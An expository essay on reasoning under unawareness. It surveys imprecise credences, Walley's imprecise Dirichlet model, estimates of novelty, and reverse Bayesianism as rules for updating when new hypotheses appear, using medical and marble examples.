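DiGiovanni (2025) holds in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that unawareness matters little in most everyday decisions, because people understand the relevant mechanisms fairly well and have usually succeeded in similar cases. For example, someone eating a sandwich can safely give a very low probability to the possibility that it will kill them in some way they haven't imagined.

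Both considerations lower the doctor's upper bound. She knows a lot about how fevers arise, and treatments based on short lists of causes have usually worked. But many patients recover from illnesses that nobody diagnosed correctly. Her record of success therefore limits the probability that an unlisted cause makes the treatment fail, which may be much lower than the probability that the fever has an unlisted cause.

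The doctor could also shrink the catch-all by describing the known causes more coarsely. For example, "an infection" and "not an infection" cover every possible cause. But DiGiovanni points out that each category then needs its own catch-all. The doctor can't choose a drug for "an infection" without asking which infections she may have missed.

### Why the hypotheses that occur to us are a biased sample

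Past discoveries are a good guide to what remains undiscovered only if they are representative of it. DiGiovanni doubts that they are, because what occurs to people depends on their interests, their conversations and what they happen to read. People with a bias towards action may think of reasons to intervene, while risk-averse people may think of reasons not to.

The doctor's late diagnoses may not be representative of the causes still missing from her lists. Suppose she has made ten in her career, and eight were infections. If she specialises in infections, an overlooked infection might be four times as likely to occur to her as an overlooked cause of another kind. She should then expect eight out of ten if the two kinds are equally common, so her record alone doesn't show that about 80 per cent of the missing causes are infectious.

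To correct for this, she would need to know how likely she was to think of each hypothesis given various possible contents of the catch-all. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can pin down these probabilities when the catch-all concerns the whole future, and that we can't assume the biases cancel out just because we don't know their direction. A doctor can at least consult post-mortems, which sometimes reveal illnesses nobody suspected.

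Bias can also distort her estimate of the catch-all's probability. Colleagues are more likely to remember and write up surprising cases, which makes surprises look more common than they are. The no-alternatives argument has a similar weakness. Twenty researchers with the same training may all overlook the same theory, in which case their failure to find an alternative is little more evidence than one researcher's failure would be.

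### Carving the parasite out of the catch-all

Philosophers use John Earman's phrase "shaving off" for separating a new hypothesis from the catch-all. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, the prior of the old catch-all equals the prior of the new hypothesis plus the prior of what remains of the catch-all. If an agent has a credal set, this must hold for every probability function in the set.

Suppose the doctor had reserved 0.05 to 0.5 for "something else". The parasite and the remaining catch-all must then add up to between 0.05 and 0.5 under every function. How they divide that total depends on the parasite's share, which is the probability of a parasite given that the cause is neither viral nor bacterial. If each share can go with each total, the results are as follows:

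| Parasite's share of the old catch-all | Parasite | Remaining catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.01 to 0.4 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

In the last row, the constraint alone keeps the credence in the parasite at or below 0.5 but gives it no lower bound except 0. The doctor may have better evidence about the parasite's share of the catch-all than about the catch-all's size. If 12 of the 30 patients with unlisted causes had parasites, a share of about 0.4 is reasonable, however unsure she is about that size.

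Her original interval for the parasite, 0.05 to 0.4, doesn't fit this reservation well. A function that gave the old catch-all 0.05 can give the parasite 0.05 only by leaving zero for every other unlisted cause, and updating by Bayes' rule could never raise that zero. To keep some probability in reserve under every function, she must let the parasite's probability go below 0.05 or decide that she should have reserved more at the start.

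She also can't combine the two intervals freely. In the second row, the parasite and the remaining catch-all can each be as high as 0.4, but no function may give 0.4 to both, because the old catch-all would then have had 0.8. A function that gives the parasite 0.4 can give the remaining catch-all at most 0.1.

Earman worried that repeated shaving off would give later theories smaller and smaller probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn say their version, which never puts a definite number on the catch-all, avoids this problem. But the doctor has set an upper bound, so the worry applies to her. If each new cause takes at least a fifth of what is left, the catch-all can have at most 0.4 after the parasite and 0.32 after the next discovery. She may raise the bound again if thinking of the parasite makes her suspect she has missed more than she thought, but she needs a separate reason to do so.

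The limit of 0.5 applies to her credences before she takes account of the evidence. If a strange blood test made her think of the parasite, its probability given the test may be much higher, just as contamination rose from 0.001 to 0.86 for the food inspector. But people can always invent a hypothesis that fits the evidence they already have. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn lacks the standard Bayesian guarantee that a person's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis, because an endless stream of false hypotheses tailored to past data could prevent this. The paper's remedy is to let a new hypothesis gain no support from old evidence. That seems too strict for the inspector, who has good reason to blame her test strips for the five positives she has already seen.

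### Which bounds are principled

Probability theory requires the probabilities of the parasite and the remaining catch-all to add up to that of the old catch-all, as long as the doctor has not changed her mind about the total. It also requires a failed search to count in favour of the known theory when the five assumptions hold. Neither requirement determines the 0.05 or the 0.5, which depend on her judgement about which past cases resemble this one, how thorough the search was and which kinds of cause she tends to overlook. The objection about arbitrary endpoints therefore still applies to them.

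The interval can be narrower when there are good records of similar cases, because less is left to judgement. A doctor who can check the records of 200 similar fevers can defend a fairly narrow interval for "something else", while a physicist who has only a few past scientific revolutions to go on, all in different fields, should use a much wider one.

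## The imprecise Dirichlet model when the categories are unknown

The doctor could turn her records into intervals with a method that the statistician Walley (1996) devised for cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. His example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. You don't know which colours it contains, and you want the probability that the next marble will be red. As Bernard recounts in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), Walley imagined six draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red.

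### From one prior to a set of priors

A Bayesian starts with a prior over the proportions of colours in the bag. A convenient choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has two ingredients. One is an expected share t for each colour, and these shares add up to 1. The other is a total strength s, which measures how firmly the person holds those expectations. If there are K colours with true shares θ₁ to θ_K, the density is proportional to

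θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × θ₂^(st₂ − 1) × … × θ_K^(st_K − 1).

Suppose that n of the first N draws are red, and that t is red's expected share. Bayes' rule then gives another Dirichlet distribution, and the probability that the next marble is red is

(n + st) / (N + s).

This is the proportion of red you would get by adding s imaginary marbles to the real ones, with a fraction t of the imaginary ones red.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps s fixed and includes every possible assignment of expected shares. Red's share t can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of red is lowest as t approaches 0 and highest as t approaches 1, which gives

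- a lower probability of n / (N + s), and
- an upper probability of (n + s) / (N + s).

With s = 2, the results are as follows:

| Red marbles seen | Draws | Probability that the next is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 0.02 |

The width of the interval is s / (N + s) for every colour, so the first s draws halve it.

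With a set containing every possible prior, the range would also start at 0 to 1, but it would stay there whatever you drew, which is an extreme case of belief inertia. Walley's set allows learning because it restricts some probabilities from the start. For example, with s = 2 it gives "first red, then blue" a probability of at most 1/6, although the probability would be 1/4 in a large bag that was half red and half blue. In effect, anyone who uses the model assumes that colours tend to repeat. Statisticians call such a set near-ignorant, because it leaves the probability of the next colour unrestricted but restricts some others.

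### Answers that do not depend on the list

Laplace's rule of succession, a much older method, adds one imaginary marble of each listed colour, so the probability of red is (n + 1) / (N + K). If you have seen 6 red marbles in 10 draws, this is 0.58 when your list is "red" and "not red", but 0.35 when you list ten colours. Walley's model gives 0.50 to 0.67 with either list. When you merge two categories in a Dirichlet distribution, you add their strengths, so the total stays at s. Under Laplace's rule the total strength is K, so each colour you add to the list reduces the weight given to the observed draws.

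Walley required this independence from the list and called it representation invariance. It is attractive for anyone who may become aware of new categories. If a doctor has counted 12 viral cases among 20 fevers and later divides "something else" into parasites and the rest, her probability interval for a virus does not change.

Bernard gives another way to understand Walley's interval for s = 1, as the range of answers that a user of Wilfred Perks's rule could get by drawing up the list of categories in different ways. The rule divides a total strength of 1 equally among the listed categories. If the list has K categories and J of them are shades of red, the probability of red is (n + J/K) / (N + 1). By dividing red or the other colours more finely, you can bring J/K as close as you like to 0 or 1, so the answers cover Walley's interval.

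Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends imprecision on similar grounds. He wants credences to be coherent, respond to evidence and be unaffected by irrelevant differences in how someone describes the situation, and he argues that some imprecise credences do better on these three counts than precise ones. But invariance alone doesn't single out Walley's model. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, study a family of models that all satisfy a strong form of invariance. Within that family, only Walley's predictions also satisfy specificity, the condition that if you learn that the next marble is either red or blue, only your past red and blue draws should matter. De Cooman and his colleagues leave open how far Walley's model is unique outside that family.

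### How large should s be?

As s approaches 0, the interval shrinks to n/N, and a single red marble makes you nearly certain that the next will be red. As s grows, you learn less from each draw, and in the limit you learn nothing. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. With s = 1, the ends of the interval match limits that frequentists had already derived for the next observation. With s = 2, the model also covers a reasonable uniform prior that arises in estimating an average from many possible values. To cover Laplace's rule for every list, s would have to be at least K, and then the answer would again depend on the list. Bernard describes the choice of s as unsettled.

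The doctor therefore still has to choose s arbitrarily, but she does so once instead of choosing two endpoints for every hypothesis. The choice matters little for common outcomes and most for unfamiliar ones. If 60 of 100 draws are red, the interval for red is 0.59 to 0.60 with s = 1 and 0.59 to 0.61 with s = 2, but the upper probability of a colour she has never seen rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If an unfamiliar outcome would be a disaster, doubling s nearly doubles the worst expected loss from it.

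### The probability of something new

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, list several objections that statisticians raised when Walley published his paper. One is that the model learns too fast. After a single red marble, the lower probability of another red one is 1 / (1 + s), which is 1/2 or 1/3 for the recommended values of s, and many people find that too high. A larger s would lower it but would also widen every other interval.

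A more serious objection, for someone worried about unawareness, is that the model ignores how many different colours have turned up. Suppose you draw 100 marbles and they are all red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble has a new colour is between 0 and 0.02. If the 100 marbles had 100 different colours, the probability would be the same, because "any colour not seen so far" is just one more category with a count of zero. But a doctor whose last 100 patients each had a different disease should expect to see another new disease.

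Coolen and Augustin's own method avoids this. They picture a wheel on which each colour occupies one continuous segment of unknown size. The N observations are N lines that cut the wheel into equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice. Lines of the same colour must be next to each other. If red has come up 6 times in 10 draws, 5 slices lie between two red lines and must be red. The slice on each side of the red block might also be red, so the probability that the next draw is red lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A new colour can fit only between lines of different colours, or in the single remaining gap if every line has the same colour. If you have seen k colours, the probability of a new one therefore runs from 0 to k/N. For one new colour that you name in advance, the upper limit is 1/N, whereas Walley's model gives the same upper limit in both cases.

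However, the answers depend on how you record the data. Suppose you draw one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble, and want the probability that the next is red or yellow. The method gives a range of 0 to 1 if you recorded the four colours separately, but 0.25 to 0.75 if you recorded "red or yellow" as one category. Coolen and Augustin defend this by arguing that a more detailed record leaves less information about each category. Their argument is hard to accept when the same person has both records, but they reply that you shouldn't judge an inference by details missing from its data. The method is also very cautious, since a colour that has appeared once still has a lower probability of 0.

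Precise methods can also estimate the probability of something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of colours seen exactly once divided by N. The reasoning is that if you set aside one of your marbles at random, its colour is missing from the rest only if you saw it exactly once. In Walley's six draws, red was the only colour that appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1/6.

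Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for a person who can't name the objects she may discover but can still form beliefs about whether the next one will be new. The simplest, from Augustus De Morgan in 1838, gives novelty a probability of 1 / (N + 1). A more general rule, due to Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, has two parameters:

- After k different colours, the probability of a new one is (αk + θ) / (N + θ).
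- The probability of a colour already seen n times is (n − α) / (N + θ).

Here α is at least 0 and below 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ makes a new category more likely at the start, and a higher α makes each past discovery of a new category add more to the probability of another. Schipper shows which preferences between bets correspond to these rules, so one can infer someone's α and θ from their choices. Both rules also satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

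The methods give very different probabilities that the 101st marble will have a new colour:

| Method | First 100 all red | First 100 all different |
|---|---|---|
| Walley, s = 2 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Coolen and Augustin | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Good–Turing | 0 | 1 |
| De Morgan | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pitman and Zabell, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

Good–Turing gives extreme answers here, and De Morgan's rule has the same weakness as Walley's model. The Pitman–Zabell rule is the most sensible of the precise rules, but its answer of 0.50 depends heavily on α. Someone with no reason to prefer a particular α could use a set of values. If α ranges from 0 to 0.5 and θ stays at 1, the probability of a new colour ranges from 0.01 to 0.50 after 100 different colours, but only from 0.01 to 0.015 after 100 red marbles. This would keep the imprecision and still count past surprises as evidence,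 although the range for α would need defending.

### When observations may be wrong

Walley's model learns from marbles because nobody mistakes a blue marble for a red one. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove that even the smallest chance of error can prevent this learning. Suppose a medical test sometimes gives false positives and false negatives. If you start from near-ignorance about how common the disease is, your probability that the next person has it still ranges from 0 to 1, however many people you test and however rare the errors are.

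The most extreme priors cause this. Take s = 2 and suppose that the first person tests positive. If the test were perfect, this result would prove that the disease exists, whatever the prior, and the lower probability that the next person is sick would be 1/3. Now suppose that the test is wrong 1 per cent of the time in each direction. Under a prior with an expected share of one sick person in 10,000, the result is probably a false alarm, and the probability that the next person is sick is only about 0.003. More extreme priors bring this probability as close to 0 as you like. After 100 positives in a row, it stays near 0 only if the prior's expected share is something like 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the set contains such priors.

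More generally, Piatti and colleagues show that Walley's lower probability for a category rises above 0 only if at least one observation could not have come from any other category, and that the upper probability falls below 1 only if at least one could not have come from that category. Doctors rarely have evidence like that, so the theorem applies to the count of diagnoses as well as to the test.

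The natural remedy is to exclude the extreme priors. If the doctor dropped every prior whose expected share of sick people was below 0.01, her lower probability after one positive test would be about 0.17. Piatti and colleagues report that learning resumed in preliminary experiments when they excluded priors too close to certainty. But they admit that the cut-off is arbitrary, and the starting interval is then no longer 0 to 1. They also point out that people who use Walley's model usually treat their observations as perfect and often get useful results. This seems a reasonable approximation when errors are rare, since nobody would take a prior of 10⁻²⁰⁰ seriously. Still, it means the doctor can't claim to have started from ignorance and learned only from the data.

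### States that come to light during the experiment

In the bag of marbles, a new colour adds another possible result of the same draw. People also discover new things to try, and their old records don't show what those things would have done. *Learning under unawareness* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2022) extends Walley's idea to cover these discoveries. Suppose a laboratory takes one sample of bacteria each day and tests every antibiotic it knows of on that sample.

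The first step is to list the states. A state specifies the result of every known drug, and one possible result is "something not yet seen". If the laboratory knows only drug A and the result "kills", there are two states. If A then slows the bacteria's growth without killing them, "something not yet seen" splits into "slows growth" and a new "something not yet seen", so there are three states. If the laboratory also discovers drug B, each state must specify B's result too, so there are nine.

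Next they choose the priors. A Dirichlet process extends the Dirichlet distribution to spaces that may have infinitely many outcomes. It has an initial guess, which assigns a probability to every event, and a total strength. However you divide the space into finitely many parts, their probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with that guess and strength. The imprecise Dirichlet process fixes the strength, which we can again call s, and includes every initial guess over the current list of states. The initial probability of any event that is neither certain nor impossible therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

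The last step is to reinterpret the past. Suppose that the laboratory discovers B on day 11. Its first ten records say what A did, but B might have killed any of those samples or none of them. The laboratory considers every complete history that fits its records, and updates every prior on every such history. If B has killed b samples by day N, and m days passed before anyone knew of it, the probability that B kills the next sample runs from

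b / (N + s) to (b + m + s) / (N + s).

At the lower end, B would have failed on all the missing days, and at the upper end it would have succeeded on all of them. In the following illustration, s = 2 and drug A kills 7 samples by day 11, 12 by day 20 and 66 by day 110, while drug B kills 1, 8 and 80 by the same days.

| Day | A kills the next sample | B kills the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0.08 to 1 |
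| 20 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| 110 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.71 to 0.82 |

B starts out much more ambiguous than A, but its interval narrows as the ten missing results become a smaller part of the record. By day 110, B is clearly the better drug. Grant and colleagues prove that, for any event the laboratory can already describe, the gap between the upper and lower probabilities almost surely shrinks to zero. They assume that, given the past, the next observation and the one after it always have the same probability distribution. They also derive the updating formula from five axioms. One requires that when a state with no previous weight first occurs, the weight it gains does not depend on which state it is.

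The extra ambiguity about B comes entirely from assuming that the missing results could all have been the same. If the laboratory ignored the days before it knew of B, the interval would be 0.33 to 1 on day 11 and 0.78 to 0.80 on day 110. Ignoring those days seems reasonable if the discovery of B had nothing to do with which samples came in. The cautious approach makes more sense if, for example, people looked for B because the bacteria were changing.

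A new result of an old drug gets no extra ambiguity. If A slows growth for the first time on day 11, the laboratory knows that A didn't slow growth on the first ten days, so the interval for the probability that it does so again is 0.08 to 0.23, as in Walley's model. The objection about surprises also applies. If A has produced a new kind of result every day for 100 days, the probability of yet another new kind is at most 0.02. On any given list of states, the priors are essentially Walley's, so the laboratory would learn nothing if it might misread any result as any other.

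In this model, the decision maker discovers a new result only when it occurs. The doctor, however, thought of the parasite without having seen a case, perhaps because it would explain the patient's symptoms. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their decision maker has no theory of what generates the data, so the model could base the doctor's probability interval for parasites on a count of past cases, but not on an argument that a parasite would explain this one.

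## Extending a set of priors when a new hypothesis appears

Once the doctor gives the parasite a probability between 0.05 and 0.4, she can't keep her credences of 0.6 in a virus and 0.4 in a bacterium, which already sum to 1. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* describes the problem with keeping such credences. In a medical version of his example, the doctor would pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the cause is a virus, and $40 for a bet that returns $100 if it is a bacterium. Together the bets break even if the cause is either of these and lose $100 if it is a parasite, so she can lose money but can't make any. She has to lower at least one of her old credences, and she needs a rule for dividing the reduction between them.

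### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule. Suppose that you already had hypotheses A and B, with credences P(A) and P(B) above zero, and write P⁺ for your credences after you think of something new. The rule is that

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from reversing what a Bayesian does when evidence rules out a hypothesis. The Bayesian removes that hypothesis's probability and scales the others up in proportion, while a reverse Bayesian adds a hypothesis and scales the others down in proportion. If the doctor later ruled out the parasite, she would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

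The rule leaves open how much probability the new hypothesis should get, so it combines easily with a set of functions. A function that gives the parasite probability p must give a virus 0.6 × (1 − p) and a bacterium 0.4 × (1 − p). Since p ranges from 0.05 to 0.4, the doctor's credence in a virus falls from 0.6 to [0.36, 0.57], and her credence in a bacterium falls from 0.4 to [0.24, 0.38]. Both old credences are now imprecise, but their ratio is still three to two under every function.

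The difference affects how she values bets. Suppose a bet pays $100 if the cause is a virus, pays nothing if it is a bacterium, and returns her stake if it is a parasite. She would still pay exactly $60 for it. But an ordinary $100 bet on a virus, which she also used to value at $60, is now worth between $36 and $57 to her.

A doctor who started with a set of credence functions can apply the rule to each one. Suppose her credence in a virus ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, and every starting function can be paired with every value of p. Her credence in a virus now ranges from 0.3 to 0.665, but the odds of a virus against a bacterium still range from 1:1 to 7:3.

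Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, roughly that a discovery leaves people's preferences unchanged as far as the old states are concerned. They also cover the discovery of a link that people had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever were breeding in the bowls. When people learn of such a link, a state that had zero probability gets a positive one, which Bayes' rule never allows, and the probabilities of the other states fall in proportion.

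The doctor's credences in the two original hypotheses fell because she had reserved no credence for "something else". If she had reserved enough, she could have taken the parasite hypothesis's credence from that reserve and left the other two unchanged.

### A set that grows and a set that shrinks

In *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022) study a person who has a single prior before a discovery and may have several after it. After the discovery, the person values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. Two conditions connect the old preferences with the new ones. Likelihood Consistency preserves the relative likelihoods of the old states, as reverse Bayesianism does. Unambiguity Consistency requires the old states to stay unambiguous, so only the new ones can be ambiguous.

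The doctor's intervals satisfy Likelihood Consistency but not Unambiguity Consistency. To satisfy both, all her functions would have to agree on the probability of each old cause, for example by giving a virus 0.48 and a bacterium 0.32. They would then all give the new causes a total probability of 0.2 and could differ only in how they divide it. If she had thought of two parasites, the probability of each might range from 0.02 to 0.18. Judged by its lowest expected value, a $100 bet on either parasite alone would be worth $2, while a $100 bet on "one or the other" would be worth $20. This fits the authors' interpretation of ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over new ones. But if she has thought of only one parasite, it must get exactly 0.2, which leaves no imprecision. Unambiguity Consistency therefore seems too strong for her, since she can't say exactly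 how likely the other causes are if she can't say exactly how likely a parasite is.

In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) present a model in which the set of priors shrinks as awareness grows. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.8 if a certain factor holds and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that a forecaster has never thought of the factor. In their model, she entertains every probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. If she then thinks of the factor and gives it a probability of 0.5, her credence in rain becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she gives it 0.9 instead, her credence becomes 0.74.

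More generally, they assume that a person who was aware of everything relevant would have a single prior. For a less aware person, they condition that prior on each combination of answers to the yes-or-no questions she has not thought of. Her set of priors contains the resulting functions and all their mixtures. With three such questions, there are eight functions before mixing. The number halves each time she thinks of one of the questions, until she has a single function.

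Grant and colleagues use an example about an epidemic to argue that someone's credences can depend on a factor she has never thought of. A policy-maker is considering a cheap hygiene campaign, and trials in different countries have given success rates too far apart to be due to chance. She can tell that something about the countries matters, but she doesn't know what. The factor is household size, and the campaign's probability of success is about 0.64 for one household size and 0.35 for the other. Once she thinks of household size and weights the two cases by how common they are, her credence in success becomes 23/48, or about 0.48. Her choice may also change. If a successful campaign is worth 1 and a costly quarantine has an expected value of 0.4, a policy-maker who looks only at the lowest expected value of each option chooses the quarantine before the discovery and the campaign after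 it.

Without the varied trials, the policy-maker would have no reason to expect her range to match the effects of factors unknown to her. The doctor has no such trials for her patient's fever.

The two models differ partly because they concern different discoveries. Grant and colleagues consider a missing factor that splits the old states, and set aside cases in which a person has left out some states altogether. In their model, the credence after a discovery is a weighted average of credences the person already entertained, so it always lies within her old interval. The parasite was missing from the doctor's list altogether, and adding it lowered her credence in a virus from 0.6 to at most 0.57. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because in *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries* (2021), a person with a single prior who discovers finer descriptions of the old states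 may still end up with ambiguous beliefs.

The more basic difference is when people have precise credences. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid assume people have them before the discovery, and treat imprecision as difficulty in judging what they have found. For Grant and colleagues, people have precise credences once they are aware of everything, so imprecision is a sign that they are missing something. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) mention this contrast in *Ambiguity and awareness*, an earlier version of their paper. Karni and Vierø describe a similar model by the economist Asen Kochov, in which people have a set of priors because they know their picture of the world may be incomplete.

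Real people can have both kinds of imprecision. Suppose the forecaster thinks of the factor but can only say that its probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her credence in rain is then between 0.38 and 0.62. The discovery narrows her range if she suspected that she was missing something and started with 0.2 to 0.8, but widens it if she suspected nothing and started with exactly 0.5. The doctor, who began with precise credences and no reserve, is in the second situation.

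### When fixed ratios give the wrong answer

Both models leave open whether to keep the old ratios. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives a case in which you can't keep them all. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their one-to-one ratio, your credence that the other tenant is singing has to be zero.

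Restricting the rule to hypotheses that exclude each other doesn't help. It would still keep "the landlord" and "a tenant" at 0.5 each, and "the landlord" and "Bob" equal, so the other tenant would again have probability zero. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal and let "a tenant" become more likely.

Mahtani then describes a second case with the same structure. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Now heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. With some illustrative numbers, the two cases look like this:

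| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob is singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Another tenant is singing | none | 1/3 |
| The coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The coin lands with a lion showing | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| The coin lands with Stonehenge showing | none | 1/5 |

Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction can fix the rule, because the cases have the same form but need opposite answers. One restriction, from Steele and Stefánsson, preserves the ratio between credences in any two hypotheses that both exclude the new one. It works in the singer case but not in the coin case, where it would require the credences in heads and the lion to stay equal.

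A set of functions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that the functions assign Stonehenge values from 0 to 0.4, and that each assigns equal values to heads and the lion. Your credence that a fair coin will land heads would then range from 0.3 to 0.5, merely because you had learned about the pictures on coins. Only the function that assigns zero to Stonehenge would assign the correct value, 0.5, to heads.

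Mahtani's own explanation is that people can have attitudes to possibilities they have not consciously considered. Hearing about another tenant would surprise you only mildly if Bob lives in what looks like communal accommodation, but it would astonish you if he and his landlord are close friends of yours and you know their cosy flat well. Mahtani thinks these reactions reveal an attitude you already had, and that such attitudes determine which credences should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes instead that we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for the credences.

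It also helps to ask where the old credence came from. Your 0.5 for heads came from the coin's being fair, not from the number of pictures you know of, whereas your 0.5 for "a tenant" came from having thought of one tenant. Suppose the doctor thinks of a virus she had overlooked. If her 0.6 for "a virus" came from records of past fevers, the new virus's share should come out of that 0.6. If she got 0.6 by adding up her credences in the viruses she could think of, the total should probably rise.

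Steele and Stefánsson describe a different kind of failure, in which a new possibility changes what the old evidence supports. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. If you had given an affair 0.8 and warm friendship 0.2, you might now give an affair 0.4 and warm friendship 0.6. Planning a party is compatible with warm friendship and explains why warm friends would meet in secret, so what you saw now favours an affair less strongly.

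A defender of fixed ratios could divide this episode into two steps. You first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios intact, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, because the learning would have no apparent cause. They add that splitting old possibilities can upset the ratios. In their cinema example, you realise that the film's language may be easy or hard. You think the owner is simple-minded and will prefer easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy.

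*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) proposes a more permissive rule for people who learn something as they become aware of it. For example, a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The evidence excludes no part of A or B, so their ratio must stay at two to one, but C may become less likely relative to both. If C2 had half of C's probability, his new credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. If he has no idea how C's probability divides between the variants, his credence in A can range from 1/2 to 2/3 and his credence in C1 from 0 to 1/4.

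Piermont's rule allows nearly any change when the evidence cuts across everything the person had thought of. But when the person has ruled nothing out, as with the surprise party, the rule keeps the odds between old hypotheses fixed. Anyone who accepts Steele and Stefánsson's example must therefore regard the rule as incomplete.

### How little the usual arguments require

Philosophers have several arguments that people should use Bayes' rule to revise their credences on new evidence. Pettigrew takes six of them and asks what each would require when awareness grows.

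Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by their expected results, measured either by the success of your choices or by the accuracy of your beliefs. To calculate how well a plan would do in a situation, you have to know which credences it would give you there. You can know this when the plan concerns evidence, because the situation determines what you would learn. But the situations you have conceived of don't determine what you will think of next. So you can't calculate the expected results of a plan for new hypotheses, and these arguments permit any response to them.

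On another pair of arguments, your present credences must be a weighted average of the credences you might come to have. This rules out very few plans for changing your credences. Suppose you are equally confident that your friend Jan is on the left and on the right. You could plan to raise "right" to 7/12 if you think of a distinction within the left, and to raise "left" to 7/12 if you think of a distinction within the right. Neither change makes sense, but the plan is allowed because your two possible credences in "right", 7/12 and 5/12, average to your present 1/2.

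The last two arguments use your old credences to judge which new ones look best. When a discovery splits an old possibility, these arguments require you to leave your old credences exactly as they were. When it adds a possibility outside your list, as the parasite did, they don't constrain your new credences, because the old ones don't cover that possibility.

Even the strict requirement for splits applies only if you still trust your old credences, and Pettigrew thinks a discovery can reasonably end that trust. Suppose you have credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might decide that you would have given all four positions 1/4 if you had known of them from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal then rises to 1/2, although you have learned nothing about Jan. This example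 is less persuasive than the singer in the shower because it relies on the principle of indifference, but Pettigrew claims only that the change is permissible.

He adds that the loss of trust is usually local. Discovering a new political position may make you reconsider what you think about Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild. He suggests that you tend to lose trust when you realise that you would now have a different credence if you had known of the new possibility all along. He is describing how people react, and he denies that any norm governs when trust should end.

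### How a small doubt can overturn a prior

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models an agent who has several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each. She acts on the prior she is most confident in. When she becomes aware of something new, she extends every prior by reverse Bayesianism and distributes her confidence in each prior over its possible extensions.

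Suppose an agent acts on whichever prior she has most confidence in. She has 90 per cent confidence in a prior that gives a proposition p a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent in one that gives it 2/3, so she acts as if p has a probability of 1/2. Then she becomes aware of another proposition, q, and has to extend each prior to cover all four combinations of truth values for p and q. She considers ten extensions of the first prior, which disagree about how likely q is, and divides the 90 per cent equally among them, so each gets 9 per cent. She considers only one extension of the second prior, so it keeps the full 10 per cent. She now has most confidence in that extension, so she switches to acting as if p has a probability of 2/3. The same thing happens if she starts with 99 per cent confidence in the first prior and considers 100 extensions of it.

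She appears to an observer to have broken the rule about ratios, because the odds of p have gone from 1:1 to 2:1. But she kept both the ratios within each prior and her total confidence in each prior. Schipper presents this both as a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalisation of it, which may suit experiences and ideas that transform a person's outlook.

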